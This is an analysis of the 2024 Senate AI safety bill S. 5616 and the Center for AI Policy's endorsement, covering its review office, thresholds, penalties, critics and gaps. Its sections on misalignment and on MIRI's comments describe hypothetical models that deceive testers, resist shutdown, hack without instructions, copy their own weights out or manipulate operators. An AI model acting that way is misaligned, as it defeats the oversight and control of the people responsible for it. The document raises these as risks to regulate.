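# The Center for AI Policy's endorsement of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

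## Who was involved and what the bill would have required

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) was a US Senate bill to create a federal office that would check the most advanced AI models before their release. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah) introduced it on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), Angus King (independent, Maine) and Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire). The office could have blocked a release over chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks or cyber risks. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, endorsed the bill on 20 December. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

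The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 as four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who joined as legislative director and later became executive director. CAIP initially wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI", a federal authority that could license advanced systems, monitor hardware and shut down development in an emergency. By May 2025, Green-Lowe was describing the mission as persuading Congress to pass laws that make developers less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models, and CAIP had drafted a complete bill of its own. He was most concerned about bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI that improves itself very fast) and a gradual loss of human power. He chose Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order. CAIP's 501(c)(4) tax status let it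 campaign openly for particular bills and candidates, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. Its money came mainly from individual donors, and it refused funds from companies that design or build AI software or hardware, so it was not funded by any company the bill would regulate.

### From a licence to a power to prohibit

The bill grew out of a two-page outline, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which Romney, Reed, Moran and King attached to a letter of 16 April 2024 to the senators leading the chamber's work on AI. In the letter, the four senators conceded that a dedicated person with some expertise could already find much of the dangerous information online (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They worried about a single tool that would gather this knowledge and give it to non-experts who type simple prompts. Their framework would have required large sellers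 and renters of computing hardware to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have had to notify an overseer before training a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The licences would have been tiered by risk, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be released only to vetted customers or to a limited public.

The senators left the choice of overseer open among a new interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency. In the release *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, they asked for comments by 17 May. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the framework named no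 consequences for a company that broke its rules. Hassan joined only for the bill, which probably explains why some accounts, including Green-Lowe's, credit it to the original four senators.

The December bill added penalties and dropped the licence. A developer would test its own model, send the government the results with a written notice, and release the model unless an official prohibited it, whereas a licensing system requires an official's approval before release. The bill also dropped the tiers. The Under Secretary in charge could prohibit a deployment or let it proceed, but would have no express power to restrict a model to vetted customers.

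The U.S. Senate bill also dropped the earlier requirement to notify the government before training. The only written notice it required was from a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which happens after training. The bill kept traces of the older idea. It defined a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and it required developers to follow safety standards during training and report on how they did so. Section 8(e) would also have let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for those reports, so the Secretary might have required one early in development. Even then, the report would have described the developer's safeguards without notifying the government that a large training run was about to begin.

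In the joint press release *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the sponsors said they aimed to protect national security against extreme risks and keep the American AI industry dominant over foreign adversaries. Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion". The release is about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, by terrorists, criminals and hostile states. It does not mention misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend.

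### Which models, and which office

The bill covered a model if it met three conditions. Its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, added up over the whole run). It was either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. And users in the United States could access it. The last condition is awkward in a law about checks before release, because users generally can't access a model until its developer releases it. A court would presumably not have applied this condition literally, because otherwise the office would have had nothing to review.

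The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. DatacenterDynamics reported that the order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models that had learned primarily from biological sequence data. The bill dropped that threshold. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore have met the order's test but would not have been covered by the bill, even though biological weapons were among the sponsors' chief worries.

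A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models was likely to become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, concluded that rules of this kind would have to cover a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, because better training methods might let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these models. The bill's provision for updating the definition was weak because the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes, which Congress would then have had to pass. The Secretary would have made these recommendations at least every two years, based on what models could do in the CBRN and cyber fields.

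The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office (the Office) would have opened in the Department of Commerce within 180 days of enactment. Its head, an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, would have needed a national security background and Senate confirmation. Eight other bodies, including the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. The Office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal, which matters because the people it needs can earn far more at an AI company. The Center for AI Policy's statement the next day, *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), describes a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 was the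 maximum number of these special hires, not a minimum or a limit on total staff. The bill authorised $50 million for the work without specifying a period, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

### Duties on developers, data centres and sellers

The Office would have had a year from enactment to design the evaluation that each developer would run on its own model, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". The test would have had to measure whether the model's outputs could raise CBRN or cyber risks above a "baseline risk", which is a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered model. If textbooks, search engines and smaller AI models already explain a step in making a toxin, a covered model that explains the same step adds nothing to the risk.

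This definition's baseline leaves out every covered model, so a new model would have its full increase in risk counted against it even if it were no more dangerous than a rival already on sale. The baseline does include help from models below 10^26 operations, so it would rise as those models improved, and an unchanged covered model would score as safer each year. The definition also refers to "a person" without specifying their expertise. A model could add almost nothing to what a virologist can do but a great deal to what a novice can, so the Under Secretary's choice between them would have determined many results in advance.

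The Office would have used standard scoring guides to judge whether the developer had built in sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs, so a model with dangerous capabilities could have passed if its safeguards were good enough. The bill barred the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to test for anything beyond CBRN and cyber risks. The Office would have addressed other dangers only in a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", which it would have sent to Congress within three years of enactment and at least every two years after.

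During training, developers would also have had to implement two sets of standards and report to the Under Secretary that they had done so. The Office would have issued standards for red-teaming, which means structured attempts to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have set standards for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The bill's text, under which developers "shall implement" both sets, is stricter than two accounts of the red-teaming provision. The sponsors' release makes it sound like a service that would "help" developers find best practices, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* described it as an offer of assistance.

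The bill would have required much less of the owners of very large data centres. They would have had to report the location and owner's name for any site with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking for training covered models. This threshold also came from the executive order. At full capacity, such a site would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days, though in practice it would take longer because no site sustains its theoretical maximum. The reporting rule therefore applied to sites that could train a covered model within weeks. Owners would not have had to disclose who was training what there.

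The know-your-customer rules would have applied to cloud computing providers and to sellers of the advanced chips and computers that US export controls already list, but only when they dealt with foreign persons. These businesses would have had to record each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owner (whoever is really behind the purchase), as well as where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to keep those records and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. The April framework had aimed these duties at large amounts of computing, but the bill set no minimum. Unless the Office wrote one into its standards, a cloud company renting a single server to a foreign customer would have had to collect the same details as one renting out ten thousand. A foreign branch of an American company counted as a US person, so the rules would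 not have covered it.

### A worked example

In this example, a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, when the Office is already operating. The developer runs the evaluation and submits the results with its written notice. The table assumes that the Office decides to review the model, that everyone uses all the time the bill allows, and that every decision goes against the developer.

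| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice |
| 90 | Deadline for the Office to finish its review |
| 95 | Deadline for telling the developer that the Office prohibits release; the developer asks for a re-review the same day |
| 185 | Deadline for the Office to finish the re-review |
| 190 | Deadline for telling the developer the result; the developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce the same day |
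| 280 | Deadline for the Secretary to confirm or change the decision |

The whole process takes a little over nine months, and no provision suspends the prohibition in the meantime. The developer could shorten the process by skipping the re-review, since the bill does not require one before an appeal. A company that expected the Office to stand by its decision could appeal to the Secretary on day 95 and have an answer by day 185. However, the Office must grant a request for re-review and give it priority. Before making that request, the developer can repair its safeguards using the explanation, and perhaps technical feedback, that it received with the prohibition.

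Day 0 is less certain than it appears in the table, because the first 90 days run from the "acceptance" of the notice, and the bill neither defines acceptance nor sets a deadline for it. An understaffed Office might have delayed day 0 by treating a notice with little detail as incomplete. The re-review period starts when the Office receives the request, which leaves less room for delay.

If the developer ignored the prohibition and offered the model to the public for 30 days, the Under Secretary would have had to fine it up to $1 million for each day, or up to $30 million in total. The bill set no minimum, so the total could have been far lower. Anyone who knowingly deployed the prohibited model could also have gone to prison for up to ten years. This could have included executives, because the bill's definition of a person covered individuals as well as companies. No other offence carried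 a prison term. A company that skipped the evaluation, neglected its cybersecurity or failed to report a data centre would have faced fines and a possible lawsuit by the Attorney General.

### Where the presumption of approval comes from

In their release, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment", a phrase the Center for AI Policy repeated in its endorsement. The phrase does not appear in the bill, but several rules in the U.S. Senate text together have a similar effect. The Under Secretary "may" begin a review after receiving a notice, but does not have to. If the review finds insufficiently mitigated risks, the Under Secretary "may" prohibit deployment, and must tell the developer within five days of finishing the review. Section 9 forbids deployment only of models that the Under Secretary has prohibited, so a developer that has done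 its evaluation and sent its notice does not need anyone's permission to deploy.

The sponsors compared their system with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Burgan explained in the trade publication MeriTalk that this interagency committee reviews how foreign investments in the US economy affect national security. Both systems involve several agencies examining a private transaction for security risks.

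Relying on a default leaves some gaps. The bill sets no consequence for a late review, though if the Office missed the 90-day deadline, the developer would presumably have argued that the power to prohibit had expired. The Under Secretary could have opened a first review only after receiving a notice, and could have prohibited a model only after a review. Read literally, this means the Office could not have prohibited a model whose developer never sent a notice. It could have fined the developer up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene, but only developers that had sent a notice would have faced the threat of prison.

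The bill's text alone seems to allow a developer that has sent its notice to release the model the next day, while the review is still running. Before deployment, the developer must evaluate the model and notify the Office, and it would have done both. No clause requires it to wait, and section 9 does not apply until a prohibition exists. FedScoop reported that developers would have to give the Office a 90-day window. The sponsors surely intended this, and the heading "Pre-Deployment review" would make little sense otherwise, but the 90-day period in the text binds only the Office.

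How much this matters depends on how the developer released the model. A prohibition on day 95 could still have cut off customers if the developer sold access to a model on its own servers. But the bill expressly counts an open-source release as a deployment, and once the weights were published, people would have downloaded copies that no later order could recall.

The government could probably have closed this gap by regulation. Section 8(e) would have let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the evaluation and the notice, and a rule requiring notices to arrive at least 95 days before release would have worked as a waiting period. A developer that broke the rule would have risked fines of up to $1 million a day but not prison, because no prohibition would have been in place yet.

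## Why CAIP endorsed the bill, and the objections

Jason Green-Lowe issued CAIP's endorsement on 20 December 2024, about two weeks before the bill lapsed. He acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass in that Congress, but he wanted the next one to use it as a bipartisan blueprint in 2025. He called it the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems" and said it would greatly improve security "at little or no cost to innovation". He also said it combined "business-friendly elements" with strict enforcement.

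The claim that the Romney bill was the first "robust" AI bill seems right, because it had a compulsory test and a power to block releases. Congress already had plenty of AI bills, but by Green-Lowe's later account, most of them dealt with standards that companies could ignore, export controls that did not apply to American developers, or subsidies for chips and data centres. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a one-page framework for licensing AI in September 2023 but had not turned it into a bill. MacKenzie reported in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, also described the Romney bill as a first.

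Endorsing the bill had a purpose even though it could not pass. Green-Lowe has explained that congressional staff often ask who else supports a proposal, and that a lack of endorsements suggests to Congress that experts don't take the risk seriously. CAIP continued to support the bill after it lapsed. On its endorsements page, CAIP "strongly" endorses the bill, calls it "excellent policy" and asks other congressional leaders to take it up, since Romney had retired. It adds that Congress has "a long way to go" and that "every step forward is valuable". So CAIP considered the bill better than no law, but not enough.

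### Why CAIP wanted a binding federal law

Green-Lowe made his fullest case for federal legislation in May 2025, in an appeal for donations. CAIP was close to running out of money, so he had a reason to make other approaches look weak. His starting point was that no federal law required AI developers to guard against existential risks, or even to test a model before releasing it.

Green-Lowe thought voluntary standards would fail because a company that slows down for safety loses customers to one that doesn't. Even if almost every developer followed one, a single holdout could release a dangerous model. Companies that had signed up could also break their promises when keeping them became expensive. His example was OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. He said the company had broken it and paid no financial price, although many of its safety researchers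 quit.

Green-Lowe expected state laws to do somewhat better but doubted they would last. Congress can override them, and federal politicians can pressure state officials, as he said California's members of Congress did with Governor Gavin Newsom after the state legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. States also have less money than the companies they would regulate. He compared the $24 million that Meta spent on lobbying in 2024 with the $20 million budget of the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice. The comparison is loose, since lobbying and litigation are different jobs, but it gives an idea of the scale.

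Within the United States, the bill fits this argument well. Every developer of a covered model would have faced the same test and penalties, so no company would have lost ground to an American rival by complying. The argument is weaker for foreign developers. The bill covered any model that people in the United States could access, wherever its developer was based, but the government would have struggled to collect a fine from a company with no American staff or assets. If one holdout is enough to cause a disaster, that holdout could be abroad. Green-Lowe supported binding international agreements for this reason, and he thought other countries would be more willing to negotiate if the United States regulated its own companies first.

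The bill also had no clause overriding state law, so a developer could have faced both federal review and state rules. That would have suited people who wanted more safeguards but not companies hoping for a single national standard.

### Mistakes in CAIP's statement

Green-Lowe's statement differs from the bill in several places. He wrote that an Assistant Secretary would lead the Office, but the bill gives the job to an Under Secretary, a higher rank also held by the Commerce official in charge of export controls. The mistake makes the Office sound less important than it would have been, and doesn't weaken CAIP's case.

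The "team of 50 technical experts" matters more, because the Office could only provide security if its staff could judge a model's safeguards. The bill capped special hires at 50 but set no minimum, so an Office with five of them would have complied. It did require the staff as a whole to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. It didn't list chemistry, even though the Office would review chemical weapons risks, but the Under Secretary could have added it. The budget could also have kept the team small. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, 50 would have used up the whole $50 million authorisation in two years.

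Green-Lowe also wrote that both the possible jail time and the daily fines were for "known violations". Under the bill, only the prison term requires a knowing violation. The Under Secretary "shall" fine anyone who fails to comply with any provision, so a company that forgot to report a data centre would have been liable. The bill was therefore stricter than CAIP told its readers, which strengthens his claim about enforcement but weakens his claim that the terms were friendly to business.

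His description of the know-your-customer rules has a similar problem. He wrote that they applied to "major vendors of advanced AI hardware", but they also covered small sellers and cloud providers. Many more businesses would have had to comply than he implied, which matters for his claim about cost.

### Little published opposition

Very few people seem to have published criticism of this bill. MeriTalk's report quotes no opponents. *Policy Highlights, Weeks of December 23, 2024 and December 30, 2024*, by Makaryan of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, summarises the bill without objecting to it. Some free-market groups were campaigning against AI regulation at the time, but they focused on other proposals. The R Street Institute's *Think-tank leaders flag AI policies that could form ‘techlash’ revival in 2025* covers a webinar on the worst technology policies of 2024, at which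 Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, ranked a Texas bill the worst.

This silence is weak evidence that industry accepted the bill. The senators introduced it just before Christmas, and it was about to lapse, so opponents had no need to spend effort on it. The objections below come from the bill's text and from critics' arguments about other proposals.

### Cost and delay

CAIP's statement does not include an estimate of the bill's cost to developers. The evaluation would probably have cost little compared with training a covered model, which Green-Lowe has described as a billion-dollar product, but waiting for the Office could have cost far more than the evaluation.

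The Office would have had 90 days to review each model, and developers now release models much faster than that. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If all four models had exceeded the bill's training threshold, and Google had sent each notice on the model's actual release date and then waited for a full review, the first would have reached the public in late December, more than a month after the last was ready.

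The delay would not necessarily have reduced the number of releases. If the Office could review several models at once, Google would still have released four models in seven weeks, but three months later. American rivals would have waited just as long. The Office could also have chosen not to review minor upgrades. Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point above Google's previous model, and cost about 17% less per task. An official who had just cleared the previous model might reasonably have let Neon through without a review. But if the Secretary of Commerce had used the power over timelines to impose a waiting period, it could have applied even to models that nobody reviewed.

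Companies sometimes hold back their most important models for months anyway. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes lighter, cheaper models that Google released while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to release in June, was still in testing in early September. A government review could run alongside this kind of testing and add little delay. But the bill required developers to finish the official evaluation before sending their notice, and if a developer kept training the model during the review, the Office would have been judging an outdated version.

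The same episode suggests that delay harms developers. Fortune reported that the missing flagship had led many industry insiders to question whether Google could still catch up with the best models. The comparison exaggerates the harm to any one company, because Google's rivals kept releasing models while it was late, whereas the bill would have held back every American developer. But a foreign competitor that ignored the law would have gained three months on all of them.

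Green-Lowe addressed the worry about foreign competition when defending CAIP's own model legislation. He argued that much of China's progress comes from copying American technology, and that cybersecurity standards and know-your-customer rules would slow this copying more than safety audits would slow American companies. The Romney bill had both kinds of rule, so his argument partly applies to it. But he assumed a delay of about three weeks for full testing, while the bill allowed 90 days for the first review alone. He also gave no figures for how much copying the rules would prevent.

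The Trump administration later chose a shorter period, even though its scheme is voluntary: an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials had previously considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. President Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Concern that a longer wait would harm competitiveness therefore probably influenced the choice of 30 days.

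Smaller companies might have objected to the bill's definition of a developer, which included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained an existing model further for a particular purpose). A start-up that adapted an open-source covered model for law firms would apparently have had to run the full evaluation, notify the Office and meet the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, a response to a licensing proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that compliance costs discourage newcomers and protect established companies. The senators seem to have anticipated this concern, because their bill said that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". However, that statement had no legal force, and the bill did not exempt small companies.

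Together, these burdens make the claim of "little or no cost to innovation" hard to defend. CAIP could have argued instead that a delay of up to three months was worthwhile to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. To support that argument, CAIP would have needed some estimate of how likely such a disaster was and how much the Office would reduce the risk, but its statement includes neither estimate.

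### Privacy

Customers might also object that the know-your-customer rules would end anonymous access to cloud computing. Researchers, journalists and dissidents can have good reasons not to tell a company who they are. But the rules applied only to transactions with foreign persons, so the bill did not require providers to identify American customers. It counted anyone in the United States as a US person, along with American citizens and permanent residents abroad.

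A provider would have needed some way to tell which customers were foreign. An IP address gives a rough location, but a customer can disguise it, and it can't distinguish an American living in Paris from a French neighbour. Because the bill required the Under Secretary to fine companies even for accidental violations, a cautious provider might have checked everyone's identity. The rules could then have reduced anonymity for Americans, even though the bill did not require this.

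The bill required the know-your-customer standards to include privacy protections for personal and proprietary information, but left the details to the Under Secretary. Foreign customers' loss of privacy would also have depended on how broadly the Office defined the national security threats that providers had to report.

### A government veto over releases

Some critics oppose any federal power to stop a company from releasing a model. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called a bill that Hawley introduced in 2025 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason (2025) reported. The Romney bill's power to prohibit releases was also a veto, though Ball was not discussing that bill.

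The Romney bill's veto was fairly narrow. The Under Secretary could have used it only after finding that a model posed "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security. A review would also have checked whether the developer had followed the bill's other rules, but the Office could not have blocked a model because the developer broke those rules, or because the model threatened jobs or spread false information. People who object to the veto on principle may reply that Congress could widen it later, and that officials who can already block releases will tend to ask for more grounds to do so.

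Ball has also argued, with Ramakrishnan, that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Such a law could require a company to have sound safety practices without making it wait for a decision on each new model, which would suit a company that releases four models in seven weeks. But the government would be less able to stop a dangerous model from a company whose general practices look good, and stopping such models was the Office's main purpose.

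The courts might have limited the veto as well. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of restricting AI releases, accepts that requiring government approval could keep dangerous models off the market, but warns that such laws could face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and under administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions. A developer of an open-source model could have argued that an order not to publish the model's weights restricted its speech. The Romney bill required the Under Secretary to explain each prohibition, which would have helped the government defend it in court.

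Another worry is political favouritism. The President would have appointed the Under Secretary, and developers would have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, another presidential appointee, who could "confirm or change" the decision as the Secretary thought appropriate. An administration could have used this discretion to help a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The Office would have had to send Congress yearly statistics on its reviews and their outcomes, but the bill did not require it to publish its reasons for clearing or blocking a model.

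## What CAIP found missing and what it would have added

Green-Lowe thought the bill covered too little, unlike the critics above, who thought it went too far. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, he wrote that the bill dealt narrowly with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. He said it did not address AI systems that are misaligned with human values, or the risk that AI could destabilise the global balance of power. The appeal presented CAIP's draft law as more complete than anything Congress had written. When CAIP endorsed the bill in December 2024, it had described the focus on misuse without complaint.

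The Hawley–Blumenthal framework, which he faulted in the same passage for never becoming a bill, was closer to CAIP's design than the Romney bill was. Under the framework, a federal agency would have registered developers, audited models and issued licences, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

### Does the bill cover misalignment?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also endorsed the bill, read it differently. In the group's announcement, MacKenzie described it as a safeguard against "the misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. Brad Carson, the group's president, said the bill addressed the existential risks of AI.

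The Senate text mostly supports Green-Lowe's criticism. It never mentions misalignment or loss of control, and it limits the evaluation and red-teaming standards to CBRN and cyber risks. Even if a developer found that its model deceived the engineers testing it or tried to stop them from shutting it down, the Office could not have required tests for this behaviour or blocked the release because of it, unless the behaviour also created a CBRN or cyber risk.

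That exception partly supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's position. The Under Secretary could have prohibited any model that "poses" an insufficiently mitigated risk, whether a person or the model itself would cause the harm, and the bill did not define a cyber risk. A model that broke into other companies' computers without instructions would surely pose one. The bill's definition of red-teaming also includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", provided they relate to CBRN or cyber risks. A determined Under Secretary could therefore have made developers check whether their models hack on their own initiative. But a misaligned model could also do great harm by manipulating people or sabotaging research, and the Office would have had no power over that.

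The bill's definition of "deploy" leaves another gap because it covers only access outside the developer's custody. A company could have used a dangerous model internally for years without an evaluation or a review. The intelligence explosion that worries Green-Lowe could begin this way, with a company using its own unreleased AI to build better AI.

The Office could have used its studies of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" to raise misalignment with Congress, but not to act on it. Researchers had written about the danger for years, so a strict reader might not count it as unforeseen or new, though the Under Secretary could probably have included it anyway. If the bill had become law on the day Romney introduced it, the first study would have been due by December 2027. Congress would then have had to amend the law before the Office could require any test for misalignment.

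Green-Lowe's point about the balance of power is also fair. CAIP's *Model Legislation* warns that AI could destabilise the international order and lead to all-out war. The bill's sponsors treated the balance of power as something to win, and wanted American industry to "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". The security standards and know-your-customer rules might have slowed a rival's progress, but they would not have reassured a rival that feared falling behind. The four senators had written in their April 2024 letter that their framework should be the basis for international coordination, but the bill has no provision for such coordination.

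### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked for

Romney's office had received the argument about misalignment seven months before he introduced the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, answered the senators' request for comments on 17 May 2024, the deadline. In *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but asked the senators to extend it to "model autonomy", meaning harm that comes from the model's own behaviour even when its users are well-intentioned and well-informed. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer or manipulates its operators. MIRI was asking the senators to require tests for such behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily promised to run.

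MIRI wanted these tests during development as well as before release, because a model might cause harm while its developer was still training it or using it internally. The senators did not adopt this, although they did add another weapons risk, radiological, to the four kinds of risk in their framework.

The bill came closer to MIRI's request on cybersecurity. MIRI wanted standards to prevent both the theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company. The bill called for standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights" without specifying the threat, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could have covered both.

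MIRI argued that AI companies should not audit themselves. The bill left testing to the companies. The Office could have demanded additional materials, but the bill did not expressly let it test the model.

MIRI also warned that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because anyone with the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. It wanted regulators to treat an open-source model as if it had no such training. The bill left this question to the Office's scoring guides, and a lenient guide could have let a developer pass the review with safeguards that users would remove within days.

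### Why the sponsors probably kept the scope narrow

The sponsors do not explain in their letter or press releases why they left out misalignment, but their concerns about weapons went back to a Senate hearing in September 2023, which the bill cites in its findings. Romney said at the hearing that AI would let "a million people around the world" duplicate the smallpox pathogen, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. Hassan, who chaired the hearing, said Congress was not focused on risks such as terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons. The senators could also quote defence, energy and intelligence officials on these dangers, which made it easier to present misuse as an ordinary national security problem.

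Politics probably mattered too. In May 2024, the Senate leadership's bipartisan road map on AI largely avoided the subject of existential risk. IBM was telling lawmakers that AI posed no such risk and that the country did not need a licensing system. Romney, however, told Roll Call that he wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". He and his colleagues had also written that their framework would come "in addition to" proposals on other risks, so they seem to have chosen a narrow bill because it was most likely to win support.

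MIRI conceded that there was also a technical reason to leave out tests for autonomy. For misuse, experts list the most dangerous actions, and testers check whether a model helps someone carry them out. Testing for autonomy requires finding everything the model can do, which MIRI called "much harder", and it expected that developers would need to do significant new research first. The Office would have had only a year to design its evaluation. The sponsors could still have let it add autonomy tests once they existed, but they prohibited it from requiring them.

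### No public amendments

CAIP does not appear to have published any amendments to this bill. Neither its December 2024 endorsement nor its endorsements page proposes any. In March 2025, CAIP sent the White House its suggestions for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* names third-party national security audits for advanced AI as the administration's "number one priority". Those audits would have gone further than the bill's take-home test, but CAIP was asking the administration to introduce them, not proposing to amend the bill.

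CAIP may have suggested changes to the bill in private. It offers to review congressional offices' draft bills discreetly, and Green-Lowe said in May 2025 that three offices had accepted its edits. He would not name them because doing so would breach Washington norms. Some of the edits gave a safety office more power, which could describe the Romney bill or another one. Others protected the financial independence of the office's officials. Those do not match the Romney bill, which has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own and requires only that the Under Secretary have a national security background. Without the offices' names, none of CAIP's edits can be linked to this bill.

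What CAIP would have added is therefore an inference from the complete bill that it drafted for Congress.

### CAIP's own bill

The Center for AI Policy (2024) announced the first version, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 9 April 2024, a week before the senators published their framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a revised version, the *Responsible AI Act of 2025*, on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe said he had made it more acceptable to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

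| | Romney bill | CAIP's 2024 version | CAIP's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Allowed unless the Office prohibits it | Needs a permit | Needs a permit, based on a private audit |
| Who assesses the model | The developer, then the Office if it chooses | Three "AI Judges" appointed by the head of a new agency, helped by private evaluators | An independent auditor, then a federal office |
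| Dangers | CBRN and cyber | Also misalignment, self-replication and AI that advances AI | Catastrophic outcomes in general |
| Compensation for victims | None | Strict liability, with exceptions | Lawsuits by groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Hardware | Data centre locations and owners; checks on foreign customers | Permits for large collections of hardware | Security and customer checks at the largest data centres; reports on large chip sales |
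| Emergency powers | None | Suspend permits, seize weights, halt AI work | Government intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

Under the Romney bill, a developer could release its model if the Office was too busy to review it, but under either of CAIP's versions the developer would have had to wait for a permit. The 2024 version gave the agency's panels 60 days to decide, compared with 90 in the Romney bill, but it required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The 2025 announcement mentions only deployment permits. That version would have been easier on developers, but it may have given the government less control over a model that was dangerous before its release.

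Green-Lowe argued that audits should be compulsory because outside evaluators have little bargaining power when a company can decline to hire them. He said many companies give evaluators a prototype instead of the finished model and rush their work. The Romney bill avoided this problem by putting the developer in charge of the test, but that left the Office dependent on the developer's honesty.

The liability rules would have applied even after the government approved a model. Green-Lowe reasoned that officials will never know as much as the company does, so the company needs a financial reason to act on what it knows. He also wanted everyone who contributed to a disaster to be liable for all of it, so that a developer could not shift the blame to a business partner with no money. The Romney bill had fines for breaking its rules but no compensation for victims, who would have had to rely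 on existing law. Liability might have attracted some opponents of licensing, since IBM wanted the courts to hold AI companies responsible for harm, although IBM proposed this in place of federal oversight and CAIP wanted both.

On hardware, the Romney bill gave CAIP part of what it wanted. Green-Lowe thought the government should be able to pause AI development if it ever decided to, and complained that it lacked even a list of the country's data centres. The bill would have created a list of the largest ones. CAIP's 2025 version would also have required reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, so that officials could see who was accumulating them. The Romney bill was stricter in one respect, because its know-your-customer rules had no minimum size.

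The lack of emergency powers would have mattered most after a release. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model only within five days of finishing a review. If the Office had cleared a model in March and researchers had found in September that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Office could not have reopened the case. The bill allowed a second review only when a developer asked for one after a prohibition. CAIP's 2024 version would have let the government suspend the model's permit.

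CAIP described its 2025 version as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. The Romney bill fell well below that minimum because it had no independent audits, liability rules or emergency powers. CAIP did not explain in its endorsement how large it thought the gap was.

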